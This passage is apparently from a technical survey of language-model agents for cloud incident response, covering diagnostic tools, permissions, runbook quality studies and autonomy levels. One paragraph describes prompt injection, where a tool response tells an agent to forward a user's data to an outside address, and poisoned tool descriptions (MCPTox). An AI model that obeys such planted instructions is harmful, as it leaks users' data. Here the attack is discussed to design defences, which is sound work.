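Roy and colleagues compared how agents perform with and without access to diagnostic systems. Their agent used ReAct, a method where a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The agent ran on GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

In the larger experiment, the agent had only general tools, one that answered questions about the incident report and one that searched about 102,000 past Microsoft incidents. The researchers compared it with a model that received ten similar past incidents, both with and without an instruction to think step by step. Two of the researchers graded 97 answers from each method by hand.

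| Method | Correct | Contained invented facts | Wrong, but reported too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past incidents | 38 | 39 | 11 |
| Past incidents, step by step | 38 | 12 | 19 |
| ReAct agent | 34 | 4 | 39 |

The agent was not more accurate than the step-by-step method. Only the agent was right on four incidents, and only the step-by-step method was right on eight. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 39 percent of the time. The clearer difference is that the agent invented facts much less often and more often reported that it lacked evidence. Reporting a lack of evidence is the better response when the necessary tools are missing, although it earns no credit under ordinary scoring.

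The researchers also added engineers' discussions of how they had diagnosed the past incidents, but these did not clearly improve the answers. One likely reason is that a model could read about an engineer's check but could not run it on the new incident.

In the second part of the study, the researchers worked with the Microsoft team for four weeks. They replaced the general tools with one that queried the team's databases and others that searched 14 of its articles. The only information in one incident report was that a setting on a group of machines no longer matched the central record. If no customers were using the machines, the report was a false alarm. Otherwise, an engineer had to run a repair job.

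The report contained no description, so reasoning about it could not settle the question. With the database tool, the agent consistently recognized the false alarm, and it used error messages to correct queries that failed. When customers were using the machines, it also had to filter the results, which it could not do reliably without an engineer's help. On harder incidents, whose instructions were spread over several articles, it completed only one or two diagnostic steps before reaching its limit of 20 cycles.

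### Better evidence or better reasoning

Zhao and colleagues claim that agents with tools often beat assistants that only search documents because the agents obtain more evidence, not because they reason better over the same evidence. If so, a company should improve its tools before it buys a stronger model.

The study they cite for this claim, by Roy and colleagues, supports it only in part. In the measured comparison, the agent could not query any diagnostic system and was no more accurate than the other methods. The researchers also demonstrated the agent with the team's tools, but only on a few incidents and without a comparison group. The mismatched setting proves that extra evidence is sometimes indispensable, but not that evidence usually accounts for most of an agent's advantage. The agent's trouble with filtering also shows that it can have the right data and still fail to use them.

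The survey also cites *Building AI Agents for Autonomous Clouds* by Shetty and colleagues (2024) for the related point that the interface for queries, actions and audit records matters more than the prompt. This comparison does not cover how much a better model would add.

ORCA-bench, the set of on-call tasks, offers a more direct comparison because Zhao and colleagues tested agents with and without the source code. They report that access to the code changed every metric. Code could matter in the payment incident, where telemetry shows memory growing after the release and the code shows that the cache has no size limit. An agent that sees both can tell a leak from a memory limit that is merely too low. The changes Zhao and colleagues report were not necessarily all improvements, so the finding is better evidence that access matters than that more access always helps.

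In RCAtlas, by contrast, a stronger model beat a cheaper one while inspecting fewer components. Both models had access to the same telemetry, so the gain came from choosing and interpreting evidence better. The test cannot measure the value of telemetry that neither model could reach.

A fairer test of the claim would use one model in three ways. The model would first answer from the incident report alone, then investigate with tools, and finally answer in a fresh session from the evidence the investigation collected. If it were right in 35, 65 and 60 percent of cases (invented figures), the collected evidence would account for 25 of the 30 percentage points gained, and investigating step by step would account for the other five. Repeating the first run with a stronger model would show what better reasoning adds when the evidence stays the same.

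Even this design cannot fully separate the two, because deciding what to collect takes reasoning. *Cloud-OpsBench* makes a related criticism of benchmarks that give the agent a fixed set of evidence, because they test whether it can interpret the data but not whether it would have found them. A team can check its own failed investigations more simply by giving an experienced engineer the data the agent collected. If the engineer can identify the cause, the agent needs a better model or better instructions. If the engineer needs data that no tool could supply, the agent needs another tool. If a tool could have supplied the data but the agent never used that tool, the weakness is in the agent's search.

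### The risk of each added tool

Each new tool can let an agent diagnose more kinds of faults, but also break more things. A service mesh, which is software that carries and controls the traffic between services, can do both. An agent can use it to see how often checkout retries a payment, but also to change the retry setting or redirect the traffic. Zhao and colleagues therefore insist on separate permissions for reading and writing.

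Tools can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can both read customer records and send messages to outside addresses can leak the records, which it could not do with either tool alone. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look after a continuously running system, provides 19 tools, which form 171 pairs. A team that reviews tools one at a time may therefore overlook a harmful combination.

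Attackers can exploit such combinations. In one scenario from Mazumder and Lia, a user asks for an invoice summary, and the tool's response contains an instruction to forward the user's data to an outside address. One agent obeyed. The five agents passed 39 of 50 scenarios of this type. Removing an agent's ability to contact unknown addresses protects the data even if the agent is deceived. Tool descriptions can also be hostile. Mazumder and Lia cite a test called MCPTox, in which attacks using poisoned descriptions succeeded 72.8 percent of the time against the most susceptible agent.

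Read access also carries risks. A broad search can slow down a database that is already struggling, and logs may contain passwords or customer data. But read access to source code can help with many diagnoses and cannot change the running service, while permission to delete database tables does not help with diagnosis. A team can therefore grant read tools fairly freely and add write tools one by one, each for a specific repair.

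*SRE-Marathon* also separates read-only tools from tools that act. The read-only tools cover alerts, metrics, logs, traces, the service map, the platform's state and the source code. The others let the agent report an incident or make a controlled change. The benchmark records every call.

### Building limits into tools

An agent with a general command line can do whatever its account permits, including things nobody anticipated. A typed tool performs one kind of operation and accepts only inputs of a specified form. For example, a restart tool may accept the name of one running copy of the payment service but not a list of commands. The agent can still restart the wrong copy, but it cannot use the tool to delete a database.

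Zhao and colleagues want each tool to declare its inputs, its purpose, the identity it runs under, its time limit, its cost and its side effects. A separate program between the agent and the platform, the broker, checks every request against these declarations and the company's policy, removes secrets from the responses and records what happened. The broker should also hold the credentials, because a model that never receives a password cannot reveal it or use it elsewhere.

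Tools should be read-only by default, so that a forgotten setting leaves the agent with too little power instead of too much. The agent's credential must enforce this. The Microsoft team's database tool let the agent write its own queries, which made the tool flexible enough for other teams to reuse. A badly written query wastes time if the credential is read-only, but might erase records if the credential also allows writing.

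A dry run shows what a change would do without making it. It can reveal that a command would replace all ten copies of a service when the agent meant to replace one, or that the agent's credential lacks a permission the change needs. It cannot show whether the old release will handle current traffic, so the team still needs to try the change on one copy first.

Budgets limit an agent's calls, time and computing cost. They stop an agent that repeats the same search, but a tight budget can also cut off a sound investigation, as the limit of 20 cycles did in the Microsoft study. When the budget runs out, the agent should hand over its findings and the causes it has not ruled out. An agent allowed 40 reads, for example, should not use them all to find the cause, because it also needs some to check whether the repair worked.

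The following descriptions, with invented values, apply these ideas to two tools for the payment incident.

| Field | Restart one copy | Roll back the release |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Restore one unresponsive copy for a short time; does not repair a faulty release | Replace a named release with a named earlier one |
| Inputs | Copy identifier, reason, request number | Service, current release, target release, approval number, request number |
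| Credential | May restart copies of the payment service only; expires after 5 minutes | May change these ten copies from 4.12 to 4.11 only; expires once the change is finished or reversed |
| Checks before the action | At least eight other copies are healthy; no other change is in progress | 4.12 is still running; 4.11 can read the current database; window and approval are valid |
| Dry run | Names the copy and the payments it is processing | Lists the copies, changed settings and any security fixes that would be lost |
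| Side effects | Clears the memory and interrupts payments in progress | Removes every change made in 4.12 |
| Limit | One copy at a time, two restarts per hour | One attempt; starts with one copy |
| Way back | None for the lost memory, so the tool saves a copy of it first | Reinstall 4.12, if the database is unchanged |
| Sign of success | The copy handles payments normally for 10 minutes | Memory stays below 70 percent on all copies for 30 minutes |
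| Authority | On the pre-approved list | Needs an engineer's approval |

The agent can read in the restart's purpose field that a restart does not fix a faulty release. If it ignores this, it is still limited to two restarts per hour. The saved memory preserves evidence for the diagnosis but may contain card details, so the tool should encrypt it and deny the agent access.

The request number keeps a retry from repeating a write. If a restart times out and the agent sends the same number again, the broker returns the status of the original request instead of restarting the copy again. The agent must not create a new number until it has checked what happened to the old request. For the rollback, the response should also list which copies have changed, because "failed" could mean that the tool changed none of them or nine out of ten.

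A description is useful only if the tool behaves as described. Before giving the agent access, the team should run both tools in a test environment, interrupt them halfway, give them outdated information and try inputs that the broker should reject. It should repeat these tests whenever either tool changes, even if the agent's model stays the same.

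## Studies of runbooks: how documentation quality affects agents

An outdated runbook looks the same as it did when it was correct, whereas a broken tool often returns an error. An agent following an outdated runbook can carry out every step properly and still repair the wrong thing. Researchers have studied how clearly engineers write runbooks and how well agents follow them, but they have done much less research on what agents do when the procedure is wrong.

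### Defects in 92 runbooks

In *StepFly*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 92 runbooks from nine Microsoft teams. They chose runbooks that engineers had recently used for many incidents and that relied only on common data sources, such as logs and metrics. Most had 5 to 15 steps. Together, the runbooks contained 405 prewritten database queries, averaging 27 lines each.

Two researchers and two engineers labelled the defects line by line. Two people worked on each runbook independently, and the team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

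κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The study's annotators had a kappa of 0.78, on a scale where 0 means they agree no more often than by chance and 1 means they always agree. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, this would mean that they agreed in 89 percent of cases. Agreement was highest on database instructions, where a query either contains a fixed date or does not, and lowest on clarity, which is more a matter of judgement.

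| Type of defect | Share of all defects | Most common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and precision | 37.4% | No description of the action; a condition that nobody can measure |
| Database instructions | 27.2% | A fixed value, such as a time range, inside a query |
| Data flow | 20.4% | No indication of where an input comes from |
| Presentation and structure | 9.9% | Poor formatting |
| Control flow | 5.1% | No clear next step |

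These figures are shares of defects, so they don't show how many runbooks an agent could follow. Mao and colleagues conclude that most of the runbooks were not ready for automation. Runbooks that engineers rarely open may be worse, because fewer people have had a reason to correct them.

Suppose the payment team's runbook contains this step: "Check whether memory looks high since the last deployment. If so, restart and keep an eye on it." An experienced engineer knows which graph to open and what counts as high. An agent has to guess the measurement, the period, the limit, the number of copies to restart and how long to watch them. Mao and colleagues recommend giving each step a title, instructions and every possible next step with its condition. The team could rewrite the step like this:

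| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | Step 3: Find out whether memory keeps growing on the new release |
| Inputs | The list of running copies from step 1; the release number and release time from step 2 |
| Action | Run the query "memory by copy" from 30 minutes before the release until now. Memory is growing if its ten-minute average has risen three times in a row |
| Only copies on the new release are growing | Go to step 4 and prepare a rollback |
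| Copies on both releases are growing | Go to step 5 and check for a surge in traffic |
| Memory is high but level | Go to step 6 and review the memory limit |
| Any other result, or missing data | Stop and call the payment engineer on duty |

The new version also drops the restart, which was based on a misunderstanding of the fault. "Restart any copy whose memory exceeds 90 percent, one copy at a time" would be clear but would still hide the leak. The five categories mainly describe whether a reader can carry out a step, so a runbook could pass this inspection and still deserve little confidence.

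### Turning a runbook into a graph

StepFly, a system built by Mao and colleagues, uses a language model to extract a graph from each runbook before any incident occurs. Each node in the graph is a step, and each arrow leads to a possible next step under a stated condition. Every node and arrow has a status of unknown, enabled or disabled.

During an incident, an ordinary program, the scheduler, starts the first step and assigns it to an agent, which may work only on that step. When the agent finishes, it reports which conditions hold, and the corresponding arrows become enabled or disabled. A later step can start once no arrow leading to it is unknown and at least one is enabled. If step 3 finds that memory is growing only on the new release, the arrow to the rollback becomes enabled and the others disabled. The agent cannot move on to a restart, because no arrow leads there.

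The language model also converts each query into a small program with blanks, which the agent later fills in with values such as the service name and start time. When agents wrote the queries themselves during an incident, they sometimes ignored the runbook's version, left out conditions or made syntax errors.

In three runs of the conversion on 15 runbooks, the model extracted 251 of 258 queries correctly and found more than 99 percent of the steps. About 8 percent of the conditions did not match the original meaning, usually because the model had simplified them. Mao and colleagues think this may not matter much in practice, since the agent also reads the original text. But it could matter a great deal if the graph kept only the first condition in a step such as "restart if memory is above 90 percent and nobody has released a new version today". Mao and colleagues therefore have the people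 who wrote the runbook review the graph.

The researchers tested StepFly on 80 past incidents covered by these 15 runbooks. A run counted as a success only if the agent took the same path through the runbook as a human expert and reached the same conclusion. They compared StepFly with ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and using tools, and with TaskWeaver, in which one agent plans the work and another writes and runs code.

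| Method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71.3% | 61.3% |
| TaskWeaver | 80.0% | 68.1% |
| StepFly without prepared queries | 91.9% | 73.8% |
| StepFly | 94.4% | 84.4% |

The prepared queries added 10.6 percentage points for the weaker model but only 2.5 for GPT-4.1. Current models are far stronger than either, so they may need such queries less.

Experienced engineers had thoroughly revised all 15 runbooks before the test, and every method used the revised versions. The results therefore compare ways of following a good runbook, but do not show how much the revision contributed or how well StepFly would perform with the original runbooks. Running the same agents on the originals would have shown both.

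The study also shows that the order of steps affects a runbook's quality. One runbook for drops in availability checks first for known errors, then for recent releases, and last for a fault in another service. In about 73 percent of the incidents, the last check found the cause. Mao and colleagues had several agents run independent steps in parallel, which cut the running time of seven such runbooks by 51 percent on average. A team without this software could still start with the check most likely to find the cause.

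Microsoft has deployed a prototype that runs hundreds of times a week for more than 70 teams. It mainly reads data, and engineers review its conclusions before repairing anything. Mao and colleagues report that it reduced the median time to mitigate an incident by about 34 percent. They describe no comparison group, so other changes during the same period may explain part of the reduction.

### Taking the procedures away

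*Flow-of-Action* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring what written procedures contribute. Its agent has a library of standard operating procedures (runbooks) and instructions for using them. The agent looks for a procedure that matches the fault, converts it into code, runs the code and compares the result with past incidents. If no procedure matches, it writes one. The researchers injected 90 faults of nine types into a demonstration online boutique.

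With GPT-4-Turbo, Flow-of-Action scored 64.01 percent and ReAct 35.50 percent. Each figure is the average of two accuracies. For the location of the fault, the scores were 70.89 and 47.67 percent, and for its type 57.12 and 23.33 percent. The scoring is lenient towards extra guesses:

accuracy = (correct answers − 0.1 × wrong answers) / number of true causes

When a fault has one cause, an agent that names three possible causes still scores 0.8 if one of them is correct. These figures are therefore not comparable with results from RCAtlas, where only the first answer counts.

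ReAct also lacked several other parts of Flow-of-Action, including three helper agents, so the 28.5-point gap does not measure the value of the procedures alone. A second experiment removed one part at a time, using the weaker model GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 54.06% |
| Without the instructions for using procedures | 27.50% |
| Without the procedures, which also disables the instructions | 15.39% |
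| ReAct on the same model | 19.17% |

Removing the procedures lowered the score by 38.7 points, but removing only the instructions lowered it by 26.6. The remaining 12.1 points don't isolate the procedures' contribution either, because an agent without instructions makes poor use of the procedures it has. Removing any one of the helper agents also lowered the score by 19 to 20 points. Without the procedures, the system did worse than plain ReAct, which suggests that part of the loss came from breaking a design built around them.

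The experiment gives some evidence that written procedures help a weak model, as long as the model is also able to use them. The experiment did not test incorrect procedures, which are the greater danger for an agent with permission to act.

### Incidents with and without a runbook

Microsoft researchers built Nissist, an assistant that breaks runbooks and records of past incidents into small linked steps and suggests the next one. An, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked twenty engineers to handle the same five incidents, some with Nissist and some by hand. Mitigation with Nissist took 98.9 percent less time for simple incidents and 94.9 percent less for hard ones. Nissist resolved 77.2 percent of the simple incidents and 52.6 percent of the hard ones without human help.

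The engineers who worked by hand used the original runbooks, while Nissist used restructured ones, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the assistant from the effect of the restructuring. Clearer text might have helped the engineers too. The comparison also covered only five incidents. An and colleagues do not say whether they removed these incidents from the history that Nissist drew on. If they did not, Nissist may have had access to the answers.

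Before building Nissist, its developers compared about 1,000 severe incidents and found that those with a runbook took 60 percent less time to mitigate on average. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) also found that incidents at Microsoft were mitigated faster when they had a runbook, but they published only normalized times.

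Neither comparison isolates the effect of the runbook. Teams tend to write runbooks for faults that recur, and they have probably already found quick repairs for many of them. In the study of generative-AI services, automatic alerts often included a link to a runbook. People reported 38.3 percent of the incidents themselves, and these took longer to mitigate and changed teams more often. The benefit attributed to runbooks may therefore come from the alerts. Severity also distorts the comparison, because nobody was in a hurry to close the least severe incidents and they stayed open longest. A fairer comparison would follow incidents raised by a single monitor, at one level of severity, before and after the team wrote the runbook.

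Surveys by DevOps Research and Assessment found a similar association for whole teams. In the 2021 report, teams with high-quality documentation were 2.4 times as likely to meet or exceed their reliability targets. The surveys covered a team's internal documentation and asked, for example, whether it was accurate, up to date and easy to find. As with the findings on approval boards, it is uncertain what causes the association, since a well-run team may both write good documentation and run reliable services. The respondents were also describing documentation read by people, who can often fill gaps from experience.

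### Seventeen weeks at Amazon

D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, followed one team at Amazon's cloud business for 17 weeks. The team ran an online data-reporting service, and its eight engineers took turns on call. For the first eight weeks, an agent read each new ticket, searched the runbooks and posted an assessment, usually within about 36 seconds. For the next nine weeks, it also returned to each ticket after an engineer resolved it. It compared the engineer's actions with its own assessment, treated the difference as a gap in the runbooks and suggested edits.

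The study covers 232 tickets, of which 203 came from automatic alarms and 29 from customers. The table shows the alarm tickets, their average resolution time and the changes engineers made to the runbooks.

| Week of phase | Phase 1: alarms | Average days | Runbook changes | Phase 2: alarms | Average days | Runbook changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2.71 | 0 | 18 | 4.72 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.80 | 2 | 9 | 3.00 | 0 |
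| 3 | 11 | 12.91 | 6 | 11 | 5.27 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.50 | 6 | 20 | 2.35 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.67 | 4 | 11 | 4.36 | 3 |
| 6 | 14 | 1.57 | 1 | 20 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 7 | 14 | 2.36 | 4 | 26 | 8.81 | 2 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.67 | 5 | 11 | 8.00 | 1 |
| 9 | – | – | – | 9 | 3.33 | 2 |

D'Antonio and Xie report a downward trend in resolution times. Times fell after week 3 of the first phase, but in the second phase they swung between one day and almost nine, and two of its last three weeks were its slowest. Averaged over all tickets, alarms took 4.2 days to resolve in the first phase and 4.7 in the second, while customer tickets took 7.8 and about 9.6 days. A single week accounts for half of the total days that alarm tickets were open in the first phase.

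These figures do not show that the agent slowed the team down either. The study had no control group and no resolution times from before the team began using the agent, and the incidents differed from week to week. Resolution time also includes days when a ticket was waiting. D'Antonio and Xie write that they would have preferred to measure time to diagnosis, but the ticketing system did not record it.

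The effect on the runbooks is just as unclear. Engineers made 28 changes in the first phase and 21 in the second, when the agent was suggesting edits. Changes per ticket fell from 0.36 to 0.14. The paper's text gives 28 changes for the whole study, but its weekly tables add up to 49. The team may have filled the obvious gaps early, and later changes may have been better. D'Antonio and Xie admit that their measurements do not convincingly prove that the system made updates more frequent or better. They remain optimistic, partly because the engineers praised the system and wanted to keep it.

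The table shows that in weeks 6 and 7 of the second phase, the team received 48 tickets, including those from customers, but made only two changes to the runbooks. Documentation can fall behind when the system is least stable, because engineers have the least time to write then.

A follow-up by D'Antonio, Xie and Guo, *Operational Runbooks as Living Documents* (2026), analysed the wording of the same collection as it grew from 57 to 78 documents. Vague words such as "may" and "likely" became 9.7 percent more frequent, while the share of direct instructions fell by 23.2 percent. Words of obligation, such as "required" and "never", became 18.2 percent more frequent. The researchers explicitly do not treat these shifts as gains or losses in quality. "May" is sometimes the accurate word, and the collection includes design documents, which need few direct instructions. But since unclear steps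 were the most common defect in the Microsoft runbooks, a team that notices such a trend has good reason to reread the pages that changed.

### How a wrong runbook misleads an agent

Some errors in a runbook cause a visible failure. If a query names a database table that no longer exists, the database returns an error and the agent can report it. Other errors produce a believable result. Suppose the payment service now writes its memory errors to a new table, but the old, unused table still exists. The runbook's query returns no rows, and the agent may conclude that there were no memory errors. The tests with faulty tools showed how often agents accept an empty result as an answer. Similarly, a query with a fixed time range, a common defect at Microsoft, can return data from last month that shows no problem.

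An agent can also apply a correct runbook to the wrong incident. At Amazon, a faulty internal library caused a failure that no document covered. The agent retrieved a loosely related runbook on dependency problems, which did not help much, and the engineer solved the problem by intuition. A similarity search nearly always returns something, so the agent needs a minimum similarity score below which it reports that no runbook applies. Pei and colleagues use such a cut-off.

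A wrong runbook is more dangerous when the agent must follow it strictly. StepFly's graph prevents the agent from skipping steps or inventing its own, which works well with 15 carefully revised runbooks but would also make the agent follow the steps of an outdated one. An agent with more freedom might notice that the evidence contradicts the runbook, but it might also abandon a correct procedure without good reason. One compromise is to give every graph an exit, so that the agent can stop and call a person whenever an observation contradicts the runbook's assumptions.

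Nobody appears to have published an experiment that makes runbooks outdated or wrong while keeping the agent the same, although one may exist. *Flow-of-Action* removed procedures but disabled another part of the agent at the same time. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) has a suitable design but tests tool documentation instead of runbooks. It gives agents the same 212 tasks with complete tool descriptions, without descriptions of what the tools do, without descriptions of their inputs, and with no descriptions at all.

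A company that keeps its runbooks under version control could run a similar test cheaply. It would give one agent the same past incidents with the current runbook, with no runbook, with the version from six months earlier, and with a copy containing an error introduced by changing one limit or step. Besides the success rate, the team should record how often the agent notices the error and how often it proposes a harmful action.

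Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent succeeds in 80 percent of incidents with a current runbook, 60 percent with none and 45 percent with an outdated one. If a share c of the runbooks is current, the average success rate is 80c + 45(1 − c), which exceeds 60 only if c is above about 43 percent. Below that share, the team would do better to withhold all the runbooks from the agent. The required share is higher if wrong actions do more harm than missed repairs.

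### Estimating documentation confidence

The owner, versions, assumptions and validation date that Zhao and colleagues want in every runbook help an agent most if they change a number. One simple way to get that number starts with the runbook's record. If it has worked s times in n uses, a cautious estimate of documentation confidence is

c₀ = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

An unused runbook starts at 50 percent, and no runbook reaches 100 percent, however long its record. Only uses where the diagnosis was right should count, because a runbook is not at fault when an agent applies it to the wrong problem.

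Under the rule from the theory of acting and asking, the night-time configuration change needed a p of at least 88.9 percent for the agent to act independently. If the diagnosis is right 95 percent of the time, documentation confidence has to be at least 93.6 percent. By this estimate, a runbook reaches that level after 14 successes without a failure. Many useful runbooks will never have such a record, because the faults they describe occur only twice a year.

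The record also loses value as the system changes. If each release has a probability h of making the runbook wrong, confidence after k releases is

c = c₀ × (1 − h)^k

With 30 successes and no failures, a runbook starts at 96.9 percent confidence. If one release in a hundred breaks it, confidence falls to 94.0 percent after three releases and 93.1 percent after four. A team that releases twice a day would therefore fall below the required confidence by the end of the second day. The team can estimate h, the share of releases that break the runbook, from its own checks. If validations over 400 releases found four breakages, h is about one percent. Releases that restructure the database or replace a component need a separate, higher estimate.

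This is why the date of the last validation can mislead. A runbook checked a year ago may still be correct if nobody has touched the service, while one checked last week may be ten releases behind. The versions are more informative. If the runbook lists the components it depends on, only releases that change one of them need to count towards k. If a stated assumption no longer holds, for instance because the service now uses a different database, the agent should call a person, not just lower its estimate.

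The owner's name adds little to the calculation, but it gives the agent someone to ask and makes someone more likely to correct the runbook. If the owner has left the company and nobody has taken over, the agent should treat the runbook as unmaintained from the day the owner left.

Teams can collect evidence about a runbook without waiting for an incident. After each release, a program can run the runbook's read-only queries and check that they return recent data from the right tables. It can also confirm that the services, dashboards and contacts in the text still exist. These checks would catch many of the database defects that Mao and colleagues found. They don't test whether a rollback still works, so the team has to rehearse repair steps in a test environment.

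Successes should count only after someone has verified them. *AI in SRE*, a white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on Google's operations agents, describes how Google collects such judgements with little effort. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the software suggests which action resolved it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. Google uses these labels to evaluate its agents. A company could also use them to keep a record for each runbook, provided the engineer waits long enough to see whether the fault comes back.

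### Agents that edit runbooks

Engineers often have no time to update runbooks, so agents could do the work. Google already uses them for some of it. In *AI in SRE*, an article that shares its main title with the white paper, Malesevic and Heiser say that Google's agents monitor how engineers use runbooks during incidents, improve them and write new ones. They report no results on the quality of the edits.

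*DoGBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write user documentation to an expert standard. An audit of 1,267 submissions found technical inaccuracies in 36.6 percent. In 45.5 percent, the text omitted something readers needed to complete their task, such as a decision point, a check or a way to recover. In 13.3 percent, the agent updated one page but left a related one out of date. User documentation differs from runbooks, but these results suggest caution because an omitted recovery step is at least as serious in a runbook.

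The Amazon agent made a similar mistake. It suggested adding a step to check a log file that did not exist in that system, apparently because another service's runbook mentioned one. An engineer caught the error in review. Otherwise, later agents would have found the instruction in an official document and had little reason to doubt it.

An agent that learns from its own text can come to treat a mistake as a proven fix. Suppose it checks the payment service too soon after a restart and records the restart in the runbook as the cure. Each later agent follows the runbook, checks too early and records another success. After 14 leaks, the formula above gives a confidence of 93.8 percent, which is enough for an agent to act alone at night, even though no restart has ever repaired the fault.

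D'Antonio and Xie advise teams to keep an agent from reading its own feedback directly, because wrong feedback can lead it to suggest bad solutions. A team can apply this by keeping proposed edits out of the agent's search results until a person has approved them. A label on each edit should show whether a person or an agent wrote it and which incident and measurements support it. An approved new procedure should start with a confidence of 50 percent rather than inherit the record of the page it joins.

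The separate program that checks each repair also has to monitor the system long enough for a leak to reappear. Papapanagiotou and colleagues apply the same separation to software by isolating the agent that writes code from the agent that writes the tests or reviews the result. A second agent could similarly try to follow a new runbook in a test environment, without access to the first agent's reasoning, which would expose missing inputs and dead ends. However, if both agents rely on the same mistaken incident record, the second is likely to approve the wrong fix.

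Agents are better suited to finding unclear passages in runbooks than to deciding whether the content is true. Mao and colleagues built a tool, TSG Mentor, that marks defects in a runbook and suggests improvements. On the 92 labelled runbooks, it found 78 percent of the defects that people had found, and 85 percent of its marks were correct. Because it works from the text, it can detect that a step lacks a limit, but it cannot determine whether a stated limit, such as 70 percent, is still right for the current release.

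Human review is manageable while the number of edits stays small. The Amazon team's eight engineers handled about three changes a week. If every ticket had produced a change, they would have had almost 14 a week, and D'Antonio and Xie fear that engineers would start to ignore them. They recommend combining minor edits into one weekly change per runbook.

Their agent looked only for gaps, so its suggestions tended to lengthen the collection, which grew from 57 to 80 files by the paper's count. D'Antonio and Xie name bloat and outdated advice as unsolved problems. Each additional page is one more that a search can wrongly return. A maintenance agent should therefore also propose deletions, beginning with pages that apply only to releases the company no longer runs. If a reviewer approves a deletion by mistake, the team can restore the page from version control.

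## What deployed agents are allowed to do

A wrong runbook does little damage if the agent reading it cannot change anything, and most builders have limited their language-model agents in this way. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 published systems. Fourteen only gave advice (L1), and six chose their own queries but changed nothing (L2). None worked at L3, where an agent acts after a person approves. Two acted on their own within set limits (L4), but neither had controlled evidence of how this affected a production service.

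The audit covers research papers and sufficiently detailed reports on industrial systems but excludes marketing claims, so it is a better guide to what researchers have tested than to what companies run. Google and Microsoft both operate agents that can change systems, but neither company's current agent is among the 22 it covers.

### Five grades of evidence

Zhao and colleagues rated each system by its strongest tested behaviour, so plans for autonomy did not count. For example, one system writes repair scripts for supervised use, but its developers tested only whether the scripts worked, so the audit lists it at L1. A separate scale grades the evidence, and the last column applies that scale to an agent that rolls back payment releases.

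| Grade | Setting | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0, concept | A design that nobody has tested | That the design is feasible | A diagram of the agent |
| E1, benchmark | Offline test data or injected faults | Which method is more accurate | The agent finds leaks that researchers put into a demonstration shop |
| E2, production replay | Past production incidents, studied offline | Accuracy on a realistic mix of problems, with the benefit of hindsight | The agent names the faulty release in last year's incidents |
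| E3, deployment or user study | Live use, or a study with engineers | That people use the system | Payment engineers consult the agent for six months |
| E4, controlled outcome | A comparison in production that measures recovery and harm | That the system improves outcomes | Payments recover faster, with no extra damage, when the agent acts |

A grade applies only to the component that was evaluated. Microsoft's RCACopilot had a data collector in production, but its developers tested the language model's diagnoses on a year of past incidents. The collector's use in production is not evidence that the diagnoses are accurate. Another system, FLASH, worked through 250 production incidents with prepared responses in place of live tools.

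Twelve of the 22 systems have some E3 evidence, and 11 of those only advise or investigate. E3 evidence does not prove that a tool shortens outages, because a team may keep using one that doesn't. More than 70 Microsoft teams use StepFly, but its developers describe no comparison group, so its adoption doesn't prove this either.

Zhao and colleagues found that evidence about agents becomes weaker as the agents' authority increases. Researchers can measure bad advice without hurting anyone, but measuring bad actions in production means exposing customers to them.

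### Is Nissist autonomous?

The two systems at L4 are STRATUS, which undoes repairs that make things worse, and Nissist, Microsoft's assistant for following runbooks. Zhao and colleagues put Nissist at L4 because it automatically carries out the actions its software supports and passes the rest to an engineer. An and colleagues, who built Nissist, call it a copilot in their paper's title. They write that they designed it for full automation, but they describe the process as semi-automated and say it sometimes needs human intervention.

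Nissist's level depends on what it executed. In the paper's worked example, two services have lost their connection. Nissist queries network measurements, interprets the result and then checks whether other groups of servers have the same problem. These steps only read from the system, which would make Nissist an L2 agent. The paper does not list the actions Nissist took in the user study. Twenty engineers handled the same five incidents in that study, so they cannot all have been repairing a live outage.

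Nissist also doesn't fit the audit's definition of L4. An L4 agent detects incidents itself, but an engineer starts Nissist by describing the problem, and the audit notes that the Nissist paper doesn't analyze rollback. If Nissist belongs at L2, STRATUS is the only audited system with write authority, and its developers tested it only on benchmarks. The audit would then have no evidence from a language-model system changing a production service.

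### Narya: few actions and many repetitions

The only E4 result that Zhao and colleagues found comes from Narya, an older system without a language model. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes how Narya protects customers' virtual machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and one physical machine, or node, hosts several. Narya predicts which nodes will soon fail and acts before they do.

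The paper describes a case where acting early could have helped. A model gave one node a 70 percent chance of failing, but Azure took no preventive action. The node crashed 31 hours later and took 17 virtual machines offline. Azure tried to restart the node, then recreated the machines elsewhere 74 minutes after the crash.

Narya makes its predictions with 51 rules written by experts and a statistical model that looks seven days ahead. About 79 percent of its warnings are correct, and it catches about 51 percent of the failures it targets. It can then do the following:

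- steer new virtual machines away from the node, or block them completely
- move running machines to another node with only a brief pause
- disconnect machines and restore them elsewhere, which interrupts them
- reload the node's operating system while preserving the machines on it
- take the node out of service for diagnosis
- do nothing

Engineers have combined these steps into a few fixed plans. Narya chooses among the plans but cannot invent new steps. A 79 percent chance of being right was too low for an agent to act alone in the earlier example of a configuration change at night, but it can be enough for Narya because steering new machines away from a healthy node does little harm.

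To find the best plan for each type of warning, Narya divides the affected nodes among the plans at random and counts the interruptions that follow. The measure is the number of interruptions a year per 100 virtual machines:

interruption rate = (interruptions / total days the machines ran) × 365 × 100

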